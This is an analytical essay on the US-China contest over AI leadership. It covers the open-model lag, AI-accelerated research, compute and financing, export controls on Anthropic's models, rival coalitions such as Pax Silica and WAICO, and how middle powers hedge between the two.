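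The lag used to be much easier to see. *Are open models catching up*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, compares models on four tests, with the best result of each period set to 100. Llama-2-70B, the leading open model of 2023, averaged 39.9 against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. In December 2024 DeepSeek V3 averaged 94.1 against 95.5 for GPT-4o. The firm describes a cycle in which a leading lab jumps ahead and others then reverse-engineer and distil its work, so a small gap at one moment is a poor guide to the gap a year later.

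In 2026 open-weight models were about half a year behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. In July Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in June, did about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, from February. On longer simulated attacks, it was level with Opus 4.5, from the previous November. It was therefore four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still much weaker than the strongest closed American models. By October the lag was six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

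A model that is half a year behind is good enough for some purposes. Researchers at Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 study published Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users. It turned them into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. A state that wants to do this gains little from waiting for a better model, and the existence of one in California does not protect people whose browsers lack the fixes.

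### Could the lead feed on itself?

The case for a lasting lead starts with the leading labs using their own models to speed up research. A lab trains a model that can do part of its researchers' work, such as writing code, running experiments and choosing what to try next. The lab can use this model before anyone outside has it, so its next model arrives sooner. That model does more of the research, and the process repeats. A rival that depends on older models speeds up less, so the gap grows with each round.

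Anthropic published the most detailed evidence on this in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading a task means doing most of it from a general instruction while people supervise. Claude did none of the work entirely on its own, but it was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of it.

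The Chinese news site IT Home (2026) describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and messages for July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded how much of it was automated. Anthropic was therefore using a product it sells to grade that product's own contribution. The jump from 1 to 26 percent may also exaggerate the change, since a task counts only once it crosses the line between collaborating and leading, and many tasks could have been just below that line in February.

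The 26 percent also doesn't show how much faster the research goes. If Claude did that share instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. If the rest also went 1.3 times as fast, the overall speedup would be about 1.76 times. Anthropic's assessment is compatible with this range. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, though it did not believe the speed had doubled.

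That is already a large effect, and it does not require full automation. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticised an earlier Anthropic report for overlooking the chance that research could speed up greatly before AI does all of it. Choosing what to try next has been one of the harder parts of research to automate. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an internal test of this at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026.

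Whether the process keeps accelerating depends on how fast good ideas run out. Suppose each improvement makes research 1.8 times as fast, but the next one takes 1.5 times as much work because researchers find the easy ideas first. Each improvement then takes 1.5/1.8 = 0.83 times as long as the last, so if the first takes 12 months, the second takes 10 and the third a little over 8. If each improvement makes research only 1.3 times as fast, the second takes about 14 months and the third about 16. Nobody has a reliable estimate of either the speedup or the added work.

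AI speeds up the follower's research too, which makes the gap hard to interpret, because the lag in calendar time can shrink even as the leader pulls further ahead. Suppose a follower starts seven months behind, and AI makes the leader's research 1.75 times as fast as before and the follower's 1.5 times. Over the next year, the leader makes what would have been 21 months of progress at the old pace and the follower makes 18, so the gap grows from 7 months of old-pace progress to 10. But the leader now covers those 10 months of progress in 5.7 months, so the lag in calendar time falls from 7 months to 5.7.

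### Chips and electricity

AI research depends on experiments, which need chips. An AI agent can write the code for a new idea in minutes, but testing the idea may mean training a model for days or weeks. More agents could produce more ideas, but the tests would still have to wait for the same chips. Epoch AI calls many Chinese and open-model developers "compute-poor" and notes that this makes experiments harder to run.

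Economists often simplify research speed to the square root of the number of researchers times the square root of the number of chips. By this formula, a hundred times as many researchers with the same chips would make research only ten times as fast, so the shortage of chips would slow the feedback everywhere.

But it would slow the United States less, which has about seven times as much compute as China. If the two countries had the same number of good researchers, that lead would make American research √7, or about 2.6, times as fast. Once AI does the research, chips also determine the number of researchers, and the ratio becomes √7 × √7 = 7. China's supply of engineers, which now makes up for some of its shortage of chips, would matter much less. In Anthropic's scenario of full self-improvement, described in The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, compute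 is likewise the only limit on the pace.

The formula leaves out copying, which helps explain why the sevenfold lead in chips has so far produced a lead of only months. If American labs used their best models for research and did not sell access to them, rivals would find it much harder to copy those models through distillation. The lead could most easily keep widening under those conditions.

Electricity supply matters more over longer periods. Software can improve within weeks, but adding chips requires new data centres and power lines, which are harder to build in the United States than in China. China's spare electricity will hardly affect the outcome if self-improving AI research produces its main results within a year or two, but if that takes ten years, China has time to improve its own chips and use the spare electricity to run them.

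### Can the United States afford to lead?

Whether the United States can add those chips also depends on money. In *Foreign Affairs* in October 2026, the historian Niall Ferguson, the Oxford researcher Lisa Klaassen and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt argued that the contest may be decided by who can finance it rather than by who builds AGI first. They think empires exhaust themselves more often than they fall to a rival. Huxiu's Chinese translation (2026) of the essay summarises their central claim as a trilemma, in which a great power can perhaps manage two of technological leadership, worldwide strategic commitments and generous welfare, but rarely all three. This is close to Gilpin's trade-off between investment, protection and consumption.

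Their main example is HMS *Dreadnought*, which Britain launched in 1906. It was the first battleship to carry only big guns, and it made every older battleship obsolete, including Britain's own. Britain lost most of the advantage it had built up over a century, and Germany could compete almost from scratch. British naval spending doubled between 1900 and 1914, while the government also began paying for old-age pensions, which Parliament approved in 1908.

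The British case does not fit the trilemma very well, though. Britain kept its naval lead, its empire and its pensions until the First World War. It paid for them by taxing the rich more heavily in the budget of 1909, despite fierce opposition from the House of Lords. In 1912 Germany began to put its army ahead of its navy. Two world wars, rather than the naval race, made that combination unaffordable for Britain, and by 1945 its government debt had reached about 249 percent of GDP. The trilemma seems to depend more on what voters and parliaments are willing to pay for than on what a country can afford.

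The US government's finances are under strain, but less than Britain's were in 1945. It spent about $881 billion on interest in 2024, slightly more than the $874 billion it spent on defence, and its debt to the public was a little under 100 percent of GDP. AI adds very little to this strain because most AI spending comes from private investors. The $3.3 billion of federal non-defence AI research that Segal cites is less than half a percent of the interest bill.

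The government and the AI companies could still raise each other's borrowing costs, because they borrow from the same savers. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend trillions of dollars on chips, data centres and energy, according to an essay by Colin Kahl in *Foreign Affairs*. If this spending raised interest rates by one percentage point, the government would eventually pay about $280 billion more a year on a debt of $28 trillion, nearly as much as all private AI investment in the United States in 2025. AI could also make the debt easier to pay by enlarging the economy. The federal government collects about 17 percent of GDP in revenue, so an economy 10 percent larger would yield another 1.7 percent of today's GDP, more than half the present interest bill.

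The economist Andrew Watt objects that the essay confuses money with real resources. A state that issues the currency it owes is in a very different position from one that owes foreign currency, and he does not think that American debt, or the debt of Chinese local governments, is a crushing burden. This difference matters for the comparison with Britain, which badly needed dollars after 1945 and could not print them. But Washington can still face inflation or rising interest rates, and creating money does not supply more transformers or electricians. Such shortages may slow the American AI build-up before the debt does.

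China faces a version of the same problem, since it finances AI largely through state banks and borrowing. But it spends less on welfare and has few allies to defend, so the trilemma, if it holds, probably favours China.

### The boom as a sign of decline

Scott Timcke, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation*, sees the AI boom as a symptom of American decline. He draws on the sociologist Giovanni Arrighi, who found a recurring pattern in Dutch, British and American hegemony. Each leader first grew rich through production and trade. When profits there fell, its investors moved into finance, which brought a last period of prosperity before decline. Timcke thinks American capital has gone into AI for lack of better opportunities, and he points to high valuations, heavy losses and uncertain revenue.

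Some of his figures do look like signs of a mania. Private AI investment worldwide rose by 127.5 percent in 2025 to $344.7 billion, and the United States received 83 percent of it. Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to about $965 billion in mid-2026. Training costs have climbed from several million dollars for GPT-3 to perhaps $50–100 million for GPT-4, and forecasts for later models range from $500 million to $1 billion. If an open-weight rival appears six months after a billion-dollar model and forces that model's price down to the cost of running it, the developer has to earn back about $167 million a month in those six months, whereas the pioneers of cotton and steel had decades to recover their investments.

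Other figures fit his account badly. Anthropic's annual revenue had reached a rate of $47 billion by mid-2026, so investors were paying about twenty times revenue, a steep price but for a business with real customers. In Arrighi's pattern, capital leaves production, and the Dutch ended up lending to Britain and the British to America. But much of the AI money is going into chips, buildings and power supply inside the United States. Timcke acknowledges that the evidence is mixed and concludes that it shows neither a confident renewal nor a clear transition.

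A speculative boom is poor evidence that a hegemon is near decline. British investors lost fortunes on railway shares in the 1840s, when British power was still rising, and the country kept the railways. But chips wear out or become obsolete much sooner than railway lines, so an AI crash would leave less behind.

### What should happen to the gap

These accounts imply different things about the next few years, although Timcke and Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt focus more on the future of American power than on the gap between models.

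| Account | Implied gap to about 2029 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI spreads, as Gilpin's theory suggests | The lag stays below about a year and shrinks if progress at the frontier slows | Chinese and open-weight models fall far more than a year behind |
| The lead feeds on itself | American models pull further ahead in what they can do, even if the lag in months barely changes | Labs automate most of their research and progress does not speed up |
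| Leadership costs too much (Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt) | The gap closes if American financing fails before Chinese financing does | The United States sustains AI spending, alliances and welfare despite high interest rates |
| The boom is late-hegemonic (Timcke) | Investment falls after heavy losses, and the American lead shrinks or stops growing | AI revenue pays for the chips and data centres |

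If American progress stopped for lack of money, the lead would probably last about a year. This rough figure is based on scaling01's estimate that China would need nine to twelve months to reach the American frontier of spring 2026. The lead would shrink in much the same way if the United States slowed down deliberately and China did not.

Without such a stop, the most likely outcome combines the first two accounts. Copying would keep China within a year of the United States, while faster research and more chips would make each month of the lag matter more. This forecast is most likely to be wrong if American labs stop selling their best models, because Chinese developers would then have much less to copy.

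## Does the leading state share the benefits of AI or ration them?

On the whole, the United States rations its most capable AI but shares much of the knowledge it produces. If American labs stopped selling their best models to slow China down, they would also cut off Germany, India and every other country that uses them. In June 2026 the US government did something like this with two of Anthropic's models. China gives away models that are several months behind the American ones, though it may stop. Neither country supplies the goods that the two would have to provide together.

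### What an AI leader can supply

One person can use a public good or a club good without leaving much less for others, but a supplier can exclude people only from a club good. Economists call a good private if its owner can exclude others and each use leaves less, as with an oil reserve.

In March 2025, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues from Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment, Tsinghua University and other Western and Chinese institutions applied this scheme to AI in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. They found that knowledge about safety is much like a public good, since a published method for testing models helps everyone who reads it. But producing that knowledge takes compute, money and skilled people, which are all private goods. The table extends the scheme to other things an AI leader can supply.

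| What the leader supplies | Can it keep others out? | Does one user leave less for others? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety research | No | No | Public |
| Technical standards | Not once they are published | No, and wider use makes them more valuable | Public |
| Warnings about dangerous capabilities | Only by keeping them secret | No | Public if published, club if only allies hear them |
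| Cyber defence | Yes for the AI that finds flaws, hardly for the repairs | Very little | Club at first, then partly public |
| Access to a closed model | Yes | Only when chips are short | Club |
| Open-weight models | No | No | Public |
| Compute | Yes | Yes | Private |

Whether some of these are club goods depends on what the supplier decides. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in June 2026 that frontier AI could speed up both cyberattacks and the defence against them. Anyone could act on that warning, but it would have been a club good if the five governments had kept it to themselves.

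Public goods also differ in how many states have to contribute. The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished best-shot goods, which depend only on the single best effort, from weakest-link goods, which depend on the worst. One lab can discover how to detect deception in a model and publish the method for everybody, but protection against a catastrophic accident depends on the least careful developer of a dangerous model. A hegemon can therefore supply the detection method alone, but however large its lead, it can supply protection against accidents only by persuading or forcing every other capable state to take part.

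The leading state may hesitate to publish safety research, because the same techniques often make models more capable. Training on human feedback, for example, began partly as safety research and then made chatbots useful enough to sell. Blomquist and colleagues expect that some states will keep safety tools private to protect a technological advantage, even where sharing them would make everyone safer.

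### How exclusion changes the leader's incentives

Being able to exclude users can make a leading state more willing to supply a good. Suppose it could build an AI system that finds security flaws, at a cost of 60. The system would be worth 20 to the leader and 10 to each of ten other states. If the leader cannot exclude the others, it won't build the system, because the cost exceeds its own benefit. If it can exclude them, it can charge each state 8 for access and collect 80. Together with its own benefit of 20, that leaves the leader with a net gain of 40, while each of the other states gains 2.

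Once the system exists, serving another user costs almost nothing, but a state that can afford only 3 still goes without. If one of the ten is a rival, and keeping it vulnerable is worth 15 to the leader, the leader will turn down the rival's offer of 8. The leader can also ask its customers for things other than money, such as a promise not to buy the rival's chips. The model by Stone and colleagues implies that the leader is more tempted to do these things as its lead grows.

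Blomquist and colleagues also see a more hopeful possibility, based on the same logic as the k-group. Great powers may gain so much from AI safety that they supply it for their own sake, for example by enforcing standards that mainly suit themselves. But they warn that powers that act without consulting each other may make the race worse and undo some of the benefit.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is a good example of a club that produces a public good. In April 2026 the company restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. Only selected organisations received it, so that they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had anything similar. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports about 50 initial partners, who had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities by early June.

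The partners that Anthropic named at the launch included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, all of them American, but it did not name most of the others. A small number of Indian organisations joined when the programme expanded in June, according to Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*, but their names are also secret. The published names do not show which other countries took part.

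When Apple or a Linux developer repairs a flaw, users everywhere get the update, including those in China. Outsiders still gained less from the programme than members, who could scan all their own systems. Outsiders benefited only from repairs to software they shared with a member. Free Press Journal describes the targets as systems that affect more than 100 million users. Choosing such systems is a sensible way to protect as many people as possible, but it would probably exclude the software that runs a small country's tax office.

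Security fixes can also expose anyone who is slow to install them, because attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw. Epoch AI's researchers turned Firefox fixes into working attacks using only an open-weight model. Countries outside the club therefore need people who can install updates quickly, but the poorest of these countries have the fewest people able to do so.

The US government started building its own club in June. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes an executive order directing the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse that would help American industry and infrastructure operators find and repair flaws.

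### The American offer and the June cut-off

The Trump administration wants other countries to build on American AI. In July 2025 the president ordered the creation of a programme to export it in complete packages, from chips and data centres to models and applications, with government help on financing. A country that takes the whole package would find it expensive to switch to Chinese suppliers later, so the programme could give the United States influence as well as sales.

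The government then undercut its own offer. On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that both models were now under export controls. The controls applied everywhere outside the United States and to all foreigners inside it, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). An official said another company had claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, or bypassed its safety limits with clever prompts, and that Anthropic had refused to pause the release. Anthropic then withdrew Fable 5 for everyone, including Americans.

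The government had a serious reason to worry, because a jailbroken model could help attackers as easily as defenders. But its order treated Canada the same as China. Dean Ball, who had advised the administration on AI, criticised it for removing the best models from foreign use "arbitrarily and abruptly". He told Axios that the strategy behind the export programme evidently no longer mattered to the people making decisions (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026).

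Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, makes a similar criticism and adds that many governments already wanted AI of their own and were losing patience with American technology companies. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) argues that foreign governments were likely to hear a warning not to build their future on American AI. This prediction is reasonable, because a ministry that has rebuilt its services around one model cannot replace it in a few days.

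Within a week, at the G7 summit in France, Lutnick proposed a more selective approach that would give "trusted partners" privileged access to the newest frontier models, according to CEPA's *US AI export controls cause furor*. This would be a club good in the strict sense, with Washington choosing the members. In late June, after getting the government's permission, Anthropic began giving selected organisations access to Mythos again (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*). The company had picked the members of Glasswing itself in April, but less than three months later it needed Washington's consent.

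Exclusion doesn't always work, either, and it stops honest customers more reliably than others. CEPA notes that China reportedly gained access to Mythos despite the restrictions, and that a complete cut-off of foreigners is hard to enforce.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American-led group of countries that want to secure supplies of chips, rare earths and other things AI needs. The State Department launched it in December 2025 with a nonbinding declaration. At a summit in Washington in June 2026, ten more partners joined, including the European Union, Germany, the Netherlands, Argentina and Kazakhstan. Tanner and colleagues put the total at 24 signatories. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, endorsed the principles in a separate statement. In November the United States, India and eight other members signed another declaration, agreeing to treat protecting these supply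 chains as a shared task, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026).

Pax Silica has produced more declarations than funded projects. In July the State Department invited bids for three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million each, or $150 million at most. One of the plans is a platform to speed up trusted shipments of chips and minerals, starting with a trial in Panama's ports. The Marshall Plan, which influenced Kindleberger's idea of leadership, cost about $13 billion, or roughly 5 percent of one year's American GDP at the time, while $150 million is about 0.0005 percent of GDP today. The comparison is lopsided, because many members of Pax Silica are rich and this is a single round of funding. Still, Pax Silica is hard to call generous leadership on Kindleberger's model.

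The initiative may also fail to offer what its members most want. Tanner and colleagues summarise a private discussion among policy experts in July, several of whom asked what the initiative could offer without a public plan. Many signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models. A nonbinding declaration about supply chains cannot give them that reassurance, and countries essential to the chip supply chain could reasonably ask for it in return.

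### China's open models

China's most useful contribution to other countries has come from its companies. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models have had nearly a billion downloads, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), and Moonshot's Kimi K3 is also open-weight. No government can switch off a model already running on someone else's machines. A few American models, such as Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5, are open as well.

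A model that is free to download is a public good, but people can use it only if they have access to compute, a private good that can be expensive. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. A common type of AI chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model takes 35 chips. At $30,000 each, they cost about $1 million, not including electricity. Most governments can afford that, but a rural clinic would have to use a smaller model or pay a company to run the large one.

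Chinese developers have commercial reasons to publish their weights, since free models win them users and attention that American companies would otherwise get, but those reasons may not last. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion in which experts had noticed Chinese companies moving to staged releases under commercial pressure. Chinese agencies have also discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai) whether foreigners should be able to download the companies' weights, according to a *Financial Times* report that Chatham House cites. Beijing cannot recall the models already published, but it could restrict foreign access to future ones, and at the current pace of progress the old models would be far behind within a year or two.

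### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China also wants to lead through an institution. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of the month. By November the ministry counted 38 founding members, according to the business news outlet Yicai.

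SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 founding members. Sixteen are in Asia (the list puts Russia there), 13 are in Africa, five, including Brazil, are in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three are in Europe (Belarus, Serbia and Georgia). India's World, a foreign-policy magazine, notes that no Western or strongly Western-aligned country was among the founders. SESEC quotes a Chinese estimate that the members cover nearly half of the world's population, but their populations add up to about 3.3 billion people, closer to 40 percent. More than two-fifths of those people live in China.

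*Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, calls the organisation a step towards making AI "an international public good". Any state can join the organisation, which has a Council to take decisions and a Secretariat to carry them out. It is supposed to train people, match suppliers of AI with countries that need it, encourage open-source projects and support the UN. However, SESEC asks whether members will in practice adopt standards written in China. Even a standard open to everyone can favour the companies that already meet it.

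So far, WAICO has more plans than results. China has promised about 5,000 training places through bodies such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Those two have 66 members, so that is fewer than 80 places per country. China's legislature ratified the founding agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). China was the first member to ratify it, and officials were still setting up the organisation.

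At the July discussion, speakers said WAICO was more about optics than clear commitments. One suggestion was that China had helped other countries more by releasing open models than through diplomacy. The evidence so far supports this, although few international organisations achieve much in their first four months.

### What the United Nations can supply

The United Nations has very little compute to share, but it can supply information. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair its 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and they presented the panel's first report in Geneva in July 2026. The report covers seven areas, from the direction of AI research to AI's effects on the economy and human rights. The co-chairs chose not to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. Any government can use the report,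 whether or not it helped pay for it.

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance brought all 193 UN member states together with companies, academics and civil society. The United States took part at working level. Consultations before it drew more than 1,500 written submissions, in which governments were the only group to put building countries' own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Governments therefore seem to care most about what an AI leader can most easily ration, such as computing power and training, and the UN can do little to provide these.

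The dialogue's mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027, while the panel has a three-year term. One expert whose views Tanner and colleagues report compared the UN's most plausible role to conducting an orchestra, since it could coordinate other institutions without creating new ones. The dialogue could become the kind of forum for bargaining that Keohane valued, but neither of today's leading states has worked on it as the United States did on the postwar institutions.

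### Two hegemons, or none

*Competing powers and global leadership in the 21st century* (2025) offers a more hopeful view of the rivalry, arguing that the United States and China are, for now, acting as dual hegemons. Both supply global public goods that encourage states to keep barriers to trade and investment low, with China concentrating on trade and the United States on international security. If this is right, order can survive without one dominant state or much agreement between the two powers, because each supplies different goods for its own reasons.

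Some evidence for this comes from outside AI. *China as an International Lender of Last Resort* (Horn, Parks, Reinhart and Trebesch, 2023) counts $240 billion of Chinese rescue lending to 22 countries between 2008 and 2021, so China does one of the jobs that Kindleberger gave his stabiliser. It is much worse at buying what other countries cannot sell elsewhere, which Kindleberger also wanted the leader to do. In 2025 China sold about $1.2 trillion more goods abroad than it bought. American security is also partly a club good, since treaty allies get a promise of defence that other states do not.

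AI already has a rough division of labour of this kind. A company in Nairobi can run a Chinese open-weight model on American-designed chips, using software that Glasswing's members have repaired. Nobody planned this combination, and it works because each part needs only one good supplier.

The arrangement fails for weakest-link goods, because having two suppliers does not help if each waits for the other. If criminals misuse an open-weight model, for example, governments need an agreed way to warn one another and respond, and it will not work well if one of the two countries with the best models stays out. The experts at the July discussion doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China cooperated on such specific matters. Whether the two governments can do so in direct talks is a separate question.

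In 2017 Joseph Nye named the opposite fear the "Kindleberger trap". He worried that a rising China might do too little for the international order, as the United States had in the 1930s. With AI, both powers could do too little at once. Sam Winter-Levy and Anton Leicht warn in "The AI Divide" (*Foreign Affairs*, February 2026) that competition between the United States and China could leave most other countries behind. Four months later, the cut-off of Anthropic's models showed how quickly the United States could withdraw what it had offered, and Beijing's discussions about limiting downloads suggest that China might do the same.

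The fear of rationing is more justified for the newest models and for compute than for AI in general. Open models good enough for translation, teaching or office work are already freely available. Competition for followers gives both powers some reason to keep offering more, but much less reason to offer anything that could strengthen the other side.

### Why leaders need followers

A country can be ahead in AI without leading other countries. Fang and Zhang, in *Reconceptualizing Technological Leadership*, define technological leadership as influence gained by setting and enforcing the rules and standards that others work by. They also distinguish following a leader from imitating it or buying its technology. By their definition, a country that buys Nvidia's chips becomes a follower of the United States only if it also adopts American rules about how to use them.

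Fang and Zhang studied American and Chinese policy documents from 2016 to 2025. They describe an American strategy that combines ethical rules and international partnerships with measures to hold competitors back, and a Chinese one built on infrastructure, standards and promises of mutual benefit. They conclude that the outcome of the contest will depend mainly on which country can attract and keep followers. This is more an argument than a finding, because policy documents are better evidence of what the two governments intend than of how others respond. It is still a good argument, since standards have no effect unless others adopt them.

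The United States also needs other countries in a more practical way. Its AI companies rely on Dutch machines to print the most advanced chips, Taiwanese factories to make them and South Korean memory to go inside them. Foreign customers help pay for its data centres. Because of this dependence, the United States cannot ignore its followers' complaints as a self-sufficient hegemon could.

### Align, hedge or build

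Middle powers are countries with some influence but far less than the two leaders. They can align with one supplier, hedge between the two or build their own systems, and many do some of each.

A country that aligns with the United States gets the best models and perhaps a place among its trusted partners. How much the United States can ask in return depends on the country's alternatives. Suppose access to American AI is worth 100 a year to a country, and a Chinese open-weight model is worth 80. The United States can demand at most 20, in money or concessions, before the country switches. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their models and the next-best choice was worth 30, the United States could demand 70. Even a loyal American ally that would never use a Chinese model in its armed forces therefore benefits from having one available.

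The risk of a cut-off can reverse the choice. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that Washington will withdraw the American model during the year, and that losing it would leave the country 150 worse off because its services are built around the model. The American offer is then worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 150 = 75, and the weaker Chinese model looks better. The experts at the July discussion reported that several companies were already turning to Chinese models where American ones were less accessible or affordable, or were mixing the two.

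Kazakhstan has hedged most openly. It joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and became a founding member of WAICO three weeks later. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, went to Shanghai and praised China's leadership, according to Xinhua. Singapore hedges in its choice of technology. It belongs to Pax Silica, but in 2025 its national AI programme chose to build a new model for South-East Asian languages on Alibaba's Qwen.

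Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, calls Singapore, South Korea and India "technological swing states", meaning middle powers with enough technical ability and freedom to act to influence the rivalry between the United States and China. They delay commitments, align with a power on some issues but not others, and mediate between rival sets of rules. Tran thinks they can benefit because AI systems are hard to inspect. The two powers cannot easily check each other's claims about what a model does or how safe it is, so a third country with trusted auditors could do the checking for both.

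Singapore has begun to mediate between the two leading AI states, and in 2025 it brought American, Chinese and other researchers together to agree on priorities for safety research. This kind of mediation works only while both states want it. Certifying a frontier model would be much harder than agreeing on research priorities, because an auditor needs access to the model and the developer's government can refuse it. The June order covered foreigners everywhere, so it would have barred a Singaporean auditor too.

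Building its own AI models protects a country from losing access to foreign ones, but it usually still depends on foreign chips. South Korea is paying its own companies to develop models, and in October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply the country with more than 260,000 of its newest chips. If each has the computing power of two and a half older H100s, together they equal about 4 percent of Epoch AI's estimate of the AI compute running worldwide at the end of 2025. That is a large amount for a country of 52 million people, and nearly all of it comes from one American company. If the US government stopped further sales, the chips would keep working, but South Korea would fall behind as they aged.

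A government can spend less by downloading an open-weight model and adapting it to local languages and laws. It then controls its own copy but still depends on foreign developers for the next version. South Korea could at least threaten to withhold memory chips if its suppliers cut it off. Togo and Lesotho, both members of WAICO, have nothing comparable to bargain with, and they would lose the most if Chinese companies stopped publishing their models.

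## Do restrictions on chips and minerals protect the leader's position?

American restrictions on chips have probably slowed the growth of China's computing power, though by less than Washington intended, because Chinese companies rented or smuggled many of the chips they could not legally buy. The effect on Chinese models is harder to isolate. The restrictions have also given Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. China has responded with restrictions on minerals, which have made Washington more cautious about enforcing and extending its chip restrictions.

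### Networks as weapons

Goods, money and data tend to pass through a few hubs on their way between countries. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, argue that a state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or cut an adversary off from it (the chokepoint effect). Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the practice by its purpose of gaining a bargaining advantage.

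Farrell and Newman's main example is SWIFT, the Belgium-based messaging system that banks use to arrange international payments. In 1992 SWIFT refused to share its records with an international body tracking illicit money. After the attacks of September 2001 the US Treasury issued subpoenas, which SWIFT found hard to resist because it kept a copy of its records in Virginia. In 2012 the United States and Europe pressured SWIFT into disconnecting Iran's banks, and reconnection became one of Iran's main demands in the nuclear talks. Farrell and Newman argue that Iran would have found other partners if the two powers had been able to close only their own banks to it.

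A state also needs laws and institutions that let it use the hub. Much of the world's internet traffic passed through American companies, and American intelligence agencies read a good deal of it. But Washington had few legal means of making those companies cut a country off, and it believed that an open internet served American interests. For chips, it has legal means under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulate exports and the later movement of American goods between or within foreign countries.

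Keohane and Joseph Nye were less worried about such networks, because they expected dependence to run both ways and new hubs to appear over time. New hubs have been slow to appear in finance. European governments set up their own channel for trade with Iran in 2019, but it completed only one transaction before they closed it. Chokepoints in chipmaking may not last as long as those in finance, because a new chip, unlike a new payment network, is useful to its first buyer before anyone else adopts it.

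### From lithography to the cloud

An AI chip depends on suppliers in at least five countries.

| Step | Main suppliers | Governments with most control |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography, which prints circuits with light | ASML, the only maker of the most advanced machines | Netherlands, and the United States through American parts |
| Other chipmaking equipment | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |
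| Chip design and design software | Nvidia, AMD, Google; Synopsys, Cadence | United States |
| Fabrication | TSMC, with Samsung well behind | Taiwan, South Korea |
| High-bandwidth memory, stacked beside the processor | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | United States, and the countries that host the data centres |
| Rare earths and gallium | Chinese mines and refineries | China |

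The United States makes few advanced chips itself. It uses the foreign direct product rule to restrict chips made elsewhere, claiming authority over goods made abroad with American technology or software. The rule covers nearly all advanced chips because almost every factory that makes them uses American equipment.

China refines more than 90 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). AI chips contain very little of these metals, which matter mostly for the strong magnets in cars, missiles, wind turbines and the precise motors of chipmaking machines. China's leverage over American AI policy therefore comes largely from the damage it could do to other industries.

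### American controls since 2022

In October 2022 BIS banned sales to China of AI chips that exceeded limits on processing speed and on the speed of the links between chips, and restricted the equipment for making them. The first aim, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, was to "choke off" China's access to the future of AI. Nvidia responded with the H800, which was as fast as its banned H100 but had slower links, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s. In October 2023 BIS banned the H800 too. Nvidia then designed the H20, which is much slower but has plenty of memory, so it is better suited to running models than to training them.

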